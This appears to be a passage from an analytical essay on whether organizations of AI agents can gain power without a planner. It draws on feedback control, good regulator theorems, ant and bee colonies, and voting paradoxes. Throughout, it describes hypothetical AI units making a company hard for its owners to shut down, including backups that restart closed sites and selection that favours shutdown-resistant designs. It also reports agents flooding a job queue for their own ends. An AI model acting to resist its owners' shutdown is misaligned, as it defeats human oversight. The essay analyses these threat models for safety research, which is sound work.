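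The two units can also work against each other. The reliability unit wants sites in many countries so that no single disaster can stop the service. The legal unit may want them in only a few, because every country has its own data laws and courts. If it closes sites as fast as the reliability unit opens them, the company pays for both and becomes no harder to stop. The legal unit might also insist on contracts that let the owners close the company at 90 days' notice, since a company that can leave an agreement is less likely to break it. The unit would then strengthen the owners' control by pursuing its own mandate.

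When the units' efforts do add up, the company passes the gain test. That alone doesn't mean the company is seeking power, because two units can each defend their own territory and happen to obstruct the same closure. For the company to seek power for the whole goal, the units' combined efforts have to change with what that goal requires. For example, if contracts become a poor way to keep customers online, the company has to shift from contracts to backups, even though the legal unit's mandate hasn't changed.

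A finance agent could bring this about with a simple rule that moves money each quarter to whichever unit's spending did most to keep customers online. The agent would allocate money according to the whole goal, as premise 3 requires, without considering whether the company should have more servers or longer contracts. The reliability and legal units would make those choices, each to fulfill its own mandate.

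## What feedback loops can and cannot do without a goal

The finance agent steers by the whole goal because it measures what each unit's spending did for customers. Units can also adjust to one another when no agent measures that result. The simplest way is negative feedback, in which a system compares a variable with a target (the set point) and acts to reduce the difference (the error). *The Things We Do*, a book about behavior, uses the flush toilet as an example. The set point is the water level at which a float closes the valve, and the error is how far the water still has to rise. The tank refills after every flush, although no part of the toilet represents the reason people want it full.

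### Purpose as error correction

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed that purpose largely consists of correcting errors. The idea came from Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted the positions of enemy aircraft, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The paper called behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed toward a final condition. A homing torpedo's behavior qualifies, but a clock's doesn't, because its hands aren't moving toward one. The paper held that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, since something has to signal how far away the goal is. It distinguished this from positive feedback, which adds to a signal instead of correcting it.

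A feedback loop can have the right set point and still miss it by overcorrecting. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard and swings wider each time. They compare its movement to that of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper in 1950. According to Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, he objected to nearly everything in it, including its criteria for purpose, its definition of behavior and its claim that a system may reach a "final condition". Taylor also pointed out that people don't have to watch their own behavior to find out what they are trying to do. Israel Scheffler, another philosopher, later raised the problem of the missing goal. A cat may wait at a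 mousehole when there is no mouse inside, so no signal from the goal can be guiding the cat.

Scheffler's objection is a good one, and the natural reply is that something inside the cat represents the mouse. In a feedback device, the set point represents the goal. A unit that aims to have half of its servers in use can work toward that state before it exists, because it stores the figure of 50% and compares it with its measured utilization, the share of its servers that customers are using. The unit therefore represents its own subgoal, but this doesn't settle whether anything represents what several such units achieve together.

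### Two loops that make a company grow

Suppose the hosting company's capacity unit aims at 50% utilization, which means having twice as many racks of servers as customers use. Each month it closes half of the gap:

next capacity = capacity + ½ × (2 × demand − capacity) = demand + ½ × capacity

If customers always use 100 racks and the company starts with 100, its capacity rises to 150, 175 and 187.5, and settles at 200. The gap between its capacity and 200 halves every month. If 50 racks burn down, the unit replaces them in the same way.

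If we add a sales unit that limits idle servers by adjusting its discounts so that customers always use 60% of capacity, next month's capacity is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 times this month's. The capacity unit buys racks because utilization is too high, and the sales unit fills them because they are idle. Capacity grows by 10% a month without limit, or about tenfold in 24 months, while utilization stays at 60%.

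Each unit corrects an error, but together they form a positive feedback loop. Neither has a target for growth, and nobody could predict the growth from one unit's instructions alone. If the sales unit aimed at 50%, the company would stay the same size. If it aimed at 40%, the company would shrink by 10% a month and have 8% of its racks left after two years.

The company passes the gain test but fails the rerouting test. If a regulator bans server purchases, capacity stops growing, the sales unit keeps 60% of it in use, and no part of the company looks for another way to add more. A weaker obstacle can be more misleading. If half of every order fails to arrive, the company keeps growing at 5% a month, which an observer might mistake for determination.

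A feedback loop can give up power that has stopped being useful, and so pass the stopping test, only if the change shows up in the variable it measures. If a recession leaves customers using only 40% of capacity whatever discount they get, the capacity unit disposes of racks, as it would if it had bought them to serve customers. But suppose the network has become so large that every new rack causes more outages. Customers who need reliable service leave, and the sales unit replaces them with people who want cheap storage. Utilization is still 60%, so the company keeps buying racks even though they now harm the whole goal.

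This company gains power without seeking it, unless an engineer chose the figures of 50% and 60% to make it grow. Even by the broad 1943 standard, growth isn't its purpose, because it isn't growing toward any final condition.

### Sensible rules with bad results

Loops like these can also ruin a company. Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, analyzed a model that Jay Forrester built from a study of an electronics manufacturer. The model's marketing department gets a fixed share of revenue and hires as many salespeople as its budget allows. The production department adds capacity when customers wait too long for delivery. Morecroft notes that no rule in the model computes how much capacity the company needs.

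Morecroft first ran the parts of the model separately. With unlimited supply, marketing and orders grew exponentially, because salespeople brought in revenue that paid for more salespeople. When Morecroft raised orders by 50%, the production rules gradually added capacity until utilization returned to its original 50%. Morecroft then joined the parts and changed the production rules so that managers judged delays by what had recently been normal and wanted stronger evidence of a shortage before they expanded. The company grew for 18 months and then declined, although its potential market had no limit. Long delays drove customers away, which cut the marketing budget that had driven growth.

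In a second model, information about one more variable mostly prevented the problem. *Rationality and Structure in Behavioral Models of Business Systems* (Morecroft, 1983) reduced a simulation of an office-equipment seller from more than 100 equations to 14. Market managers set sales targets 5% above what they had promised their superiors, and based those promises on recent sales. Salespeople who missed their targets worked overtime. Morecroft raised the time needed for a sale from 60 hours to 90. When only overtime could adjust, it rose from 10% to almost 40%, as expected. When only the targets could adjust, they fell slowly to a realistic level.

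With both rules, and with morale that could fall, the exhausted salespeople soon achieved less than a motivated staff would have with no overtime. The managers couldn't tell a weak market from a tired sales force, so they kept up the pressure, and sales fell until month 20. When Morecroft assumed that managers knew about morale and acted on it, this decline became much less likely. The managers did not need a representation of the company's whole objective for this. Morecroft drew the rules from interviews with people in the business, but both results come from simulations, so they show what such rules can do, not how often they harm companies.

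Anthropic tested a job queue with real AI agents in 2026. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In the run described earlier, they made more than 20,000 requests for every job the system accepted. A positive feedback loop probably contributed, since a crowded queue gives every agent a reason to send requests more often, which crowds the queue further.

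But the agents were more than simple loops. Each apparently flooded the queue to get its own jobs through, so the experiment shows local means-end reasoning with nothing managing the total. The group also didn't gain power, because the agents' efforts canceled out. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, although it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and the model.

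### Whether a good regulator must contain a model

Someone who accepts premise 3, that whatever connects the means to the goal represents the whole goal, might reply that these loops fail because they are crude. Two famous results seem to imply that any very good controller must contain a model. If so, an organization that pursues its goal well might have to represent that goal somewhere.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. They counted regulation as successful when it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

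H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the entropy H(Z) is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 100 or 200 racks, and a unit can provide 200 or 400. If it chooses at random, utilization is 50% half of the time, 25% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time. The entropy is then 1.5 bits. If it provides 200 racks when demand is 100 and 400 when demand is 200, utilization is always 50% and the entropy is zero.

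The proof begins with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in ways that lead to different outcomes. Such a regulator can always lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting toward the one that is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore gets a single outcome in each state. It doesn't need more than one response to get that outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state. In this theorem, a "model" is only a rule that assigns a response to each state.

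Conant and Ashby's theorem has little to do with goals. They begin with a set of good outcomes, but their proof uses only the entropy of the outcomes. A unit that provides 100 racks when demand is 100 and 200 when demand is 200 keeps the company permanently overloaded, but the entropy is still zero because utilization never varies. By the theorem's standard, this unit regulates as well as the one that keeps utilization at 50%.

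That overloaded unit only copies the demand figure, yet the theorem counts copying as having a model. John Wentworth criticizes this in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He adds that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it never has to work the state out. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* concludes that the main result is correct but trivial.

Wentworth fixed the theorem by giving the regulator a memory. The regulator receives data, keeps a summary, and later receives more data that determine which decision it faces. In the hosting company, a planning agent might read a market report in January, keep only a short note, and learn in June whether it has to set prices, order racks or choose a site. Suppose the agent must decide as well as possible while storing as little as possible, and the possible decisions are varied enough that any difference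 in its beliefs about the market would matter to at least one of them. Then the note has to contain exactly the probabilities that the report justifies for each state of the market.

This is a model in a much more ordinary sense, but it is a model of the market. The agent has to keep the same note whichever decision it eventually faces, so one can't tell from the note what the agent will be trying to achieve in June. Theorems about world models in more general agents raise the same question of whether a model of the world includes a goal.

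Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established the second result, the internal model principle, in 1976. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states informally that a good controller includes a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track. The familiar example of such a model is an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors.

Suppose 20 racks break down every month while demand stays at 100. The capacity unit's rule now leaves it with only 160 racks instead of 200, because it orders 20 replacements a month only when there is a gap of 40. To fix this, an engineer has the unit keep a running total, add a tenth of each month's shortfall to it, and include the total in every order. Capacity then settles at 200 and the total at 20. With no shortfall left to respond to, the unit can keep ordering the 20 racks it needs each month only because the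 running total is stored inside it.

Wonham proves a general version of this under three assumptions: the controller receives outside signals only when there is an error, regulation is perfect, and the controller's states carry enough information to identify the state of the outside source. The controller's states must then go through the same sequence as the source's. For example, a controller would need an internal daily cycle to match a daily cycle of demand exactly. Wonham also argues that a controller needs both error feedback and an internal model to keep regulation perfect when the details of the system change. *The Internal Model Principle*, a plain-language explanation on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes the assumptions as "pretty strong".

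Even when the assumptions hold, the controller models the source of the signals but not the reason for tracking them. If the owners change the utilization target from 50% to 40%, the capacity unit will build up to 250 racks, but its running total will still settle at 20. The target is in the line of code that calculates the error, so an inspector who studied only the model of breakdowns would not find it.

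*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader theorem that does involve goals. An observer decides which combined states of an agent and its environment count as good. If the agent can keep the combination in that set forever from some starting point, the observer can consistently interpret the agent as having beliefs about the environment and acting on them. For the capacity unit, the observer would list every pair of capacity and demand from which utilization stays acceptable. When the unit has 200 racks, the observer can then say it "believes" that demand is at one of the levels paired with 200 racks.

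This works even for a doorstop. It has only one state, so its "beliefs" never change, and Virgo and colleagues call that interpretation trivial. They expect a detective's beliefs to change with the evidence. In both cases, the observer supplies the goal. The theorem therefore supports Dennett's way of attributing goals to a company from outside, but does not show whether any part of the company represents those goals.

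### Loops that set new targets

The loops so far have had fixed targets, while an organization that seeks power has to form new subgoals as circumstances change. Feedback loops can do some of this. According to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the physiologist Walter Cannon noted that demands on a body can change the values it tries to maintain. William Powers, whose papers appear in *Living Control Systems* (1989), built a theory of human behavior on hierarchies of loops in which the output of one loop is the target of another. For example, a driver's loop for staying in the lane sets a target for the angle of the steering wheel, and the loop for the wheel sets targets for the arms.

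The hosting company could add a loop with a target of two hours of downtime a year. After a month with too much downtime, the loop lowers the capacity unit's utilization target from 50% to 40%. With demand at 100 racks, the unit's capacity target then rises from 200 racks to 250. The company now has a new target for spare capacity because spare capacity helps prevent outages, so the new target fits the definition of a subgoal.

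However, the engineer who connected the loops had already assumed that lower utilization means less downtime. If faulty software starts causing the outages, the upper loop will keep lowering the target to 30% and then 20%, and the company will want 333 racks and then 500. From outside, this looks like a growing appetite for compute. The loop has no way to identify better software as the solution because it can only adjust the amount of capacity requested.

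W. Ross Ashby, who later co-wrote the good regulator theorem, built a machine that could change its own connections. His 1948 homeostat had four units, each with a needle that the other units could move. When a needle went outside its limits, a switch with 25 positions changed that unit's connections to values Ashby had chosen at random. The switching continued until all four needles stayed within their limits. Ashby saw this as a clue to how animals adapt. In a passage reproduced on the web page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, he argued that genes can provide a mechanism that in any environment "will inevitably tend to adapt to that particular environment".

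A company could work in the same way. Suppose it has limits for utilization, downtime, cash and new sign-ups, and 25 possible rules for controlling each. When one of the four goes outside its limits, the company picks another rule for it at random. If a regulator bans the company from buying servers, utilization will rise too high, and the company will try rules until it happens to pick leasing. It then passes the rerouting test, although no part of it expected leasing to help. On the looser reading of "because", the company leases servers because leasing keeps utilization within its limits, so its behavior counts as power-seeking, though only for the sake of those limits.

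Blind search of this kind is slow. If only one combination of the four rules works, and the company can't tell which rules are right until all of them are, it will need an average of 390,625 tries. At one try a week, that takes about 7,500 years. If it can get each rule right separately, it needs about 25 tries for each, or roughly two years in all. An organization that finds a good route among hundreds within a day is therefore probably not searching blindly. It may be running its trials in a simulation, but comparing simulated results before acting is planning.

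A slow search could still make the company hard to close. When the owners start shutting down sites, utilization and downtime go outside their limits. The company then changes its rules at random until it finds some that keep the servers running, and these might include backups that restart one another. The search responds to a deliberate shutdown the same way it responds to an accident such as a fire, so the owners would have to turn off the search before the servers.

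## Insect colonies that gather resources without a planner

Natural selection is a slow, blind search, but it has had more than 100 million years to produce good rules for social insects. Ant colonies collect food along efficient routes and often find new ones when something blocks the old ones, and honeybee swarms are good at choosing homes. Yet Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012) write in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* that in a colony "no insect directs the behavior of another". The queen lays eggs but gives no orders. If we take a colony's whole goal to be surviving and founding new colonies, biologists can explain a great deal of what colonies do without assuming that any ant or bee represents that goal.

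### Building without a plan

*A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes two opposite explanations of insect colonies from the early 20th century. William Morton Wheeler treated the colony as an organism but couldn't explain how its members coordinated. Étienne Rabaud thought that each insect worked as if it were alone and that any cooperation was accidental. In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé connected the behavior of the individual insect to that of the colony by studying how termites rebuild their nests. He called the mechanism stigmergy, from the Greek words for "sting" and "work". In stigmergy, agents coordinate by reacting to traces that others have left in a shared environment.

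Termites build pillars from pellets of soil that contain a pheromone, a chemical that other termites respond to. At first they drop the pellets at random. Once enough pellets land together, the pheromone attracts more workers, who add more. If there are too few workers, the pheromone fades before the next worker arrives, and no pillar forms. The workers don't need a plan of the nest or any contact with each other.

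Paper wasps respond to shapes when they build. A wasp adds a new cell with a probability of about 0.55 at a spot on the comb where three of the cell's walls already exist, and about 0.057 where only two do. When Theraulaz and Bonabeau simulated wasps that followed only these two rules, the wasps built a round comb like a real one, although none of them had any information about roundness.

Traces can also trigger useless work. A solitary mud wasp builds a funnel over the entrance to its nest, and each finished stage prompts the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a partly built funnel. The hole resembled the entrance that normally prompts a wasp to start building, and the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first.

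### How ants settle on the shorter path

*Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and colleagues, 1989) describes the double-bridge experiment, in which a bridge with two branches connects a nest to food. When one branch was twice as long as the other, the colony settled on the short branch in most of 14 experiments, according to *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000). Ants lay pheromone as they walk, and those that take the short branch both ways get home first. The short branch is therefore the first to have a trail from food to nest. This trail attracts more ants, which strengthen it.

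The usual formula for the probability that an ant takes the left branch is

P(left) = (h + L)ᵃ / ((h + L)ᵃ + (h + R)ᵃ)

L and R are the amounts of pheromone on the left and right branches, and h sets how much pheromone it takes to influence the ants. The exponent a sets how strongly they favor the branch with more pheromone, and a value of about 2 fits many of the experiments. If h is 20, L is 40 and R is 20, an ant goes left with probability 60² / (60² + 40²), or 69%. If L grows to 400 while R stays at 20, the probability rises to 99%.

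This formula describes the ants' collective behavior better than that of any single ant. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants*, tracked ants in an open arena and found that they turn toward the side with more pheromone by an angle proportional to (L − R)/(L + R), a much weaker preference than the formula implies. But an ant makes many small turns before it reaches a fork. Its drift toward the stronger side grows with the number of steps, while its random wobble grows only with the square root of that number. A weak preference at each step can therefore become a strong one at the fork, so even the rule for choosing a branch need not exist inside any ant.

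Other species choose the short path in a different way. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that in the black garden ant, turning back partway contributed much more to this choice than laying trails did.

### How harvester ants adjust their foraging

Red harvester ants in the American desert search individually for scattered seeds and don't lay trails to them. Foragers lose water in the heat, and the colony regains it from fats in the seeds they collect. They usually search until they find a seed, so they return sooner when food is plentiful. Ants waiting inside the nest entrance touch antennae with returning foragers, and they leave sooner when these contacts are more frequent.

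To test this, Prabhakar and colleagues ran 62 trials in which they removed returning foragers for about three minutes. Fewer ants then left the nest, and departures recovered with a delay after the researchers let foragers return again. The team modeled the rate of departures, α, as

αₙ = max(αₙ₋₁ − qDₙ₋₁ + cAₙ − d, α_min)

In each short time slot n, Aₙ is the number of ants that return with food and Dₙ is the number that leave, which varies randomly around the rate αₙ. Each return raises the rate by c, each departure lowers it by q, and d makes it fade. The rate never drops below a small minimum. If d is zero, as in the team's simulations, and the rate is well above the minimum, it holds steady when qD = cA. With c and q both at 0.05, this means one ant leaves for each ant that returns, so if returns halve, departures eventually halve too.

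The team chose the best value of c separately for each trial, which makes a good fit easier to get. The simulated departures also followed the returns more closely than the real departures did, so the model probably leaves something out. But in the experiment, the researchers reduced foraging without changing the supply of seeds, so the ants were responding to returning foragers rather than to an estimate of how much food was outside.

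### How a swarm compares nests

When a honeybee colony divides, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, and a few hundred scouts look for a new home. In *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (2006), Seeley, Visscher and Passino offered swarms four 15-liter boxes and one 40-liter box, which is much better for storing food and raising young. Nearly all the swarms chose the large box, although scouts never found it first.

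A scout advertises a site with a waggle dance, whose angle and duration indicate direction and distance. She may repeat the dance circuit 100 times or more for an excellent site but does fewer repetitions for a mediocre one, so more bees visit the better site and dance for it too. The swarm starts preparing to fly when about 15 scouts are at one site at the same time, even if others are still dancing for another. When researchers split the scouts among five identical boxes placed close together, scouts gathered slowly at each box, and the swarm took an average of 442 minutes to take off instead of 196.

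Scouts also interrupt each other's dances with stop signals. A stop signal is a brief vibration that a scout usually delivers by butting a dancer with her head, and a dancer who receives several tends to stop. *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which two swarms each chose between two identical boxes, and the researchers marked the visitors to each box with a different color. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other box and 24 from scouts of their own.

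A model in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* shows why this helps. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and u the share that is uncommitted. Then

dx₁/dt = γu + ρux₁ − αx₁ − βx₁x₂

The terms stand for scouts who discover the site, scouts recruited by dances, scouts who lose interest, and scouts stopped by the other side. Subtracting the matching equation for x₂ gives the change in the first site's lead:

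d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (ρu − α)(x₁ − x₂)

A small lead grows only if ρu exceeds α. In a steady tie with x scouts on each side, the first equation gives ρu − α = βx − γu/x. Without stop signals, β is zero and the right-hand side is negative, so any lead shrinks and the swarm stays deadlocked. Strong enough stop signals make the right-hand side positive and break the tie, even though both sides use them equally, because they return scouts to the uncommitted pool, where the side with more dancers recruits more of them.

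### Colonies under the three tests

Colonies easily pass the gain test. They acquire food, water and nests, and harvester colonies also compete with their neighbors for foraging area.

Insect colonies do fairly well on the rerouting test. In *Optimisation in a natural system*, Reid, Sumpter and Beekman (2011) gave Argentine ants a maze based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with 32,768 possible paths to food. After an hour, the researchers blocked the shortest paths and in some trials opened a new bridge in the middle. BioEd Online reports that about 83% of colonies used a shortest path in the first hour and that the success rate after the change was almost 86%. The ants searched near the blockage instead of following their trails back to the nest.

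Colonies adapted better if they had explored the maze before there was any food in it, because the ants had already left pheromone along other routes. Part of their success may therefore come from earlier exploration and not a new response to the obstacle. The pheromone is somewhat like a capacity unit's stored list of fallback suppliers. Army ants also bridge gaps with their own bodies, and they have "no leader, no architect ant", according to the biologist Simon Garnier, quoted in the science magazine *Nautilus*.

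The results of the stopping test depend on what information reaches the insects. Harvester ants stop leaving the nest if no forager returns for long enough, which might happen when a predator is outside. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* gives an example in which this takes 20 minutes. Honeybees that meet danger at a food source direct stop signals at dancers advertising it, according to *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*. *Hive Minded* found that when food quality changed, the bees sending stop signals probably did not know about the change. A colony can therefore give up a resource that has become less useful even if the insects that curb its use don't know that it has.

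But Argentine ants can get stuck on a longer route. In 18 other double-bridge experiments, the researchers added the short branch 30 minutes after the long one. The colonies kept using the long branch because it already had a trail and the pheromone faded too slowly for them to switch.

Army ants can fail much worse. They are nearly blind and follow the tracks of the ants ahead, so if a column closes into a loop, it may circle until the ants die of exhaustion. Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) describes one such loop, called a mill, that the naturalist William Beebe found in British Guiana. It was 365 meters around and in many places six lines of ants wide. Most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae as if moving to a new home, and every lap renewed the trail they were following. Unlike harvester ants, which respond to foragers that have found seeds and so to something outside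 the colony, the ants in a mill respond only to one another.

### Whether natural selection did the reasoning

Premise 3 is that whatever connects the means to the goal represents the whole goal. A defender of this premise could say that these colonies resemble the company whose engineer wrote down a server reserve and left. The ants follow rules that work because natural selection matched means to ends long ago.

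Natural selection probably explains why colonies' foraging suits their conditions. For selection to shape foraging, colonies have to differ in lasting ways that affect how many new colonies they produce. Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013), in *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*, ran 94 trials with 17 colonies over three years and found differences in foraging that persisted from year to year. They also found that returning foragers had a weaker effect on how quickly others left the nest in dry air, when foragers lose more water on each trip. *Independent evolution of a living bridge* (2026) reports that Old World army ants evolved bridge-building separately from their New World relatives. Similar problems may have favored similar solutions, although neither study measured whether colonies with these habits left more descendants.

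However, the comparison with the engineer doesn't save premise 3. The engineer thought about customers and downtime before choosing a number, whereas selection involves no thought, because colonies with worse rules leave fewer descendants. So even the weaker premise, that something represented the whole goal at some time, appears to be false of ants. On the looser reading of "because", a colony still gathers food because food helps it survive, since the habit helped earlier colonies survive and persists as a result.

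The history of selection also explains the failures, because selection can only favor rules that worked in conditions past colonies met often enough. Closed loops may be too rare in the forest for selection to have removed the risk of milling, or guarding against them may harm colonies more than milling does.

### What could replace selection in an AI organization

Developers could produce something similar by training. Suppose they simulate many versions of the hosting company, each with slightly different rules for its units, and keep the versions with the most customers and least downtime. The surviving versions might hold large reserves of servers and restart closed sites, especially if the simulation counts a deliberate closure as downtime. No agent in them would need to have considered whether either habit serves the owners' objective.

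The blind search that would take the company about 7,500 years at one try a week would take an average of six and a half hours if developers ran 1,000 one-minute simulations at a time. But the developers had to write the whole goal into the scoring, so unlike ants' rules, these companies' rules came from something that represented the whole goal. The training might also produce agents that plan, in which case the companies would no longer resemble ant colonies.

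Competition between companies is closer to natural selection. If customers and investors copy whichever AI organizations are still operating after ten years, designs that are hard to shut down will be overrepresented, even if nobody chose or noticed that property. This selection favors survival, which may conflict with the owners' objective, for example if they wanted the company to run for only two years.

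Language models have another source of means-end knowledge in human practice. A unit that has never seen the owners' objective may add backups and sign long contracts because the text it learned from describes successful companies doing so. People in those companies worked out what these habits were good for, but with their own goals in mind, so the unit might bring in habits suited to a company meant to last. It might also infer the owners' objective from its instructions, which an ant cannot do. Insect colonies are therefore better evidence of what is possible without a planner than of how language models will behave.

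Engineers can also copy the insects' rules and correct them. Bonabeau and colleagues describe route-finding software in which simulated ants mark good routes. Its designers made the marks fade much faster than real pheromone, typically by half each round, so that the software wouldn't get stuck on a mediocre route.

### A representation with no single location

Another defense of premise 3 is that the colony itself represents things. The dances on a swarm record the sites that scouts have found, and better sites get more dances. This record also guides the swarm's behavior, because more dancing brings more scouts to a site, which leads to takeoff. *Swarm cognition in honey bees* (Passino, Seeley and Visscher, 2008) lists "a spatially distributed memory" among the features that swarms share with brains. Seeley and colleagues also compare scouts to neurons, because in both systems groups of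 units gather noisy evidence for different options and inhibit one another until one group reaches a threshold. If a brain can compare options although no single neuron does, it is hard to see why a swarm couldn't.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of representation supports this view. It holds, roughly, that what a signal represents depends on the conditions under which responding to it helped in the past. On this theory, an ant trail can represent a route worth following, and when ants circle in a mill, the trail falsely represents such a route.

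Each scout bee in a swarm prefers a large cavity with a small entrance, and she adjusts her dancing to the quality of the site she has seen. The swarm as a whole compares the sites. It therefore comes close to planning for the subgoal of a good nest, although no single bee does the planning. The dances represent only nest sites, and nothing in the process represents the colony's survival, the further goal that a good nest serves.

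If an AI organization stored its comparisons this way, an inspector would not find them by reading every agent's instructions. Suppose purchasing agents add a mark to a shared list whenever a supplier delivers quickly, and favor suppliers with many marks. The marks amount to a ranking of suppliers, although no agent has compared them. An inspector could test this by erasing or adding marks and watching where the orders go, much as Seeley and colleagues delayed the bees' takeoff by adding boxes, without changing the bees themselves.

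## Groups that hold attitudes no member holds

The purchasing agents' marks rank suppliers that no agent has compared. A group can go further and adopt a decision that every member has considered and rejected. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2003) explained how this happens and argued that such groups can be agents in their own right.

### A purchase that every agent opposes

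Pettit's example is a company owned by its workers, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree to make this sacrifice if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet each condition has majority support.

The same thing can happen in the hosting company. Suppose the owners put three agents in charge of large purchases, and a data center comes up for sale. The agents agree that the company should buy it if, and only if, demand will exceed capacity, the offer is sound and the company can afford it. They then judge as follows:

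| | Will demand exceed capacity? | Is the offer sound? | Is it affordable? | Should the company buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on the purchase itself, they unanimously reject it. If they vote on the three conditions and a chair draws the conclusion, the company buys the data center. Pettit calls the first procedure conclusion-centered and the second premise-centered. A group can follow its members' views on every question and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent and sometimes overrule them. Pettit calls this choice the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already found the problem in courts, where judges may have to decide both whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke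 it.

The choice of procedure affects how much the company acquires. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. When all three conditions hold, the premise-centered procedure buys 72% of the time and a direct vote 52%. When exactly one condition fails, the premise-centered procedure buys 8.3% of the time and a direct vote 4.5%. A company therefore buys more if its owners switch it from a direct vote to voting on each condition, even though no agent has become more inclined to buy. The gap would be smaller if the agents ran on the same language model and made many of the same mistakes.

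A group can't avoid the dilemma by voting on decisions without discussing reasons, because its past decisions become premises for later ones. For example, the agents might vote two to one in January to promise hospitals a service that never stops, and two to one in June that keeping this promise would take a second data center. When they vote in September on whether to buy one, the agent that opposed the promise and the agent that doubted the need both vote no. The company must now buy the data center against the majority's vote, reverse an earlier decision, or contradict itself.

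Pettit argues that a group with a purpose can't keep contradicting itself, because actions based on conflicting judgments can't all advance the same purpose. It also can't always drop its earlier commitments, or nobody would take it seriously. So it will often let old decisions settle new ones. A company could become hard to stop this way, even if most of its agents opposed the steps that made it so.

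### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, asked whether any voting rule could solve the problem. They required the group's judgments to be complete, consistent and deductively closed. In other words, for every proposition the group must accept either it or its negation, never both, and it must accept whatever follows from what it has accepted. The members' own judgments already meet these standards. List and Pettit then set three conditions for the rule:

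- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the members swap judgments with one another.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They proved that no rule meets all three conditions if at least two members judge two independent propositions, their conjunction and its negation.

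The proof for three agents starts with a case in which one agent accepts both P and Q, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. P, Q and "not both P and Q" then have two supporters each. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's judgment on each proposition can depend only on the number of supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "both P and Q", and closure then requires it to accept P, which it has rejected.

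Real groups function by giving up some condition, and which one they give up determines whether an inspector could find a single agent that shares all of the group's judgments. If a group gives up anonymity and treats one member's judgments as its own, that member is such an agent.

One member also holds all the group's attitudes if the agents' views line up in a certain way. Suppose an odd number of agents can be arranged in a row, perhaps from the most cautious to the most expansionist, so that for each proposition all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. Majority voting then produces consistent results, and they match the judgments of the agent in the middle.

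A group can also give up completeness and adopt a proposition only if more than (k − 1)/k of the members support it, where k is the number of propositions. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each adopted proposition. Even if no member rejects more than one, the dissenters make up less than the whole group, so at least one member accepts everything the group does. But the group leaves many questions open. In the data-center case there are four propositions and three agents, so the rule requires unanimity. The company would decide against the purchase but take no position on demand, the offer or the price.

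The premise-centered procedure gives up systematicity because it treats votes on premises differently from votes on conclusions. It doesn't guarantee that any member agrees with the group, which is how the company ends up with a data center that every agent opposed.

### When a group counts as an agent

Saying that the company "wants" the data center could mean several things. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List distinguishes aggregate, common and corporate attitudes. An aggregate attitude summarizes what the members think, like the result of an opinion poll. An attitude is common when every member holds it, believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe this too, and so on. A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent and guides what the group does.

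In the data-center case, these attitudes conflict. Every agent opposes the purchase, so the aggregate attitude is opposition. If the agents have all seen the votes and know that the others have too, opposition is also their common attitude. But the company is about to buy, so its corporate attitude is in favor.

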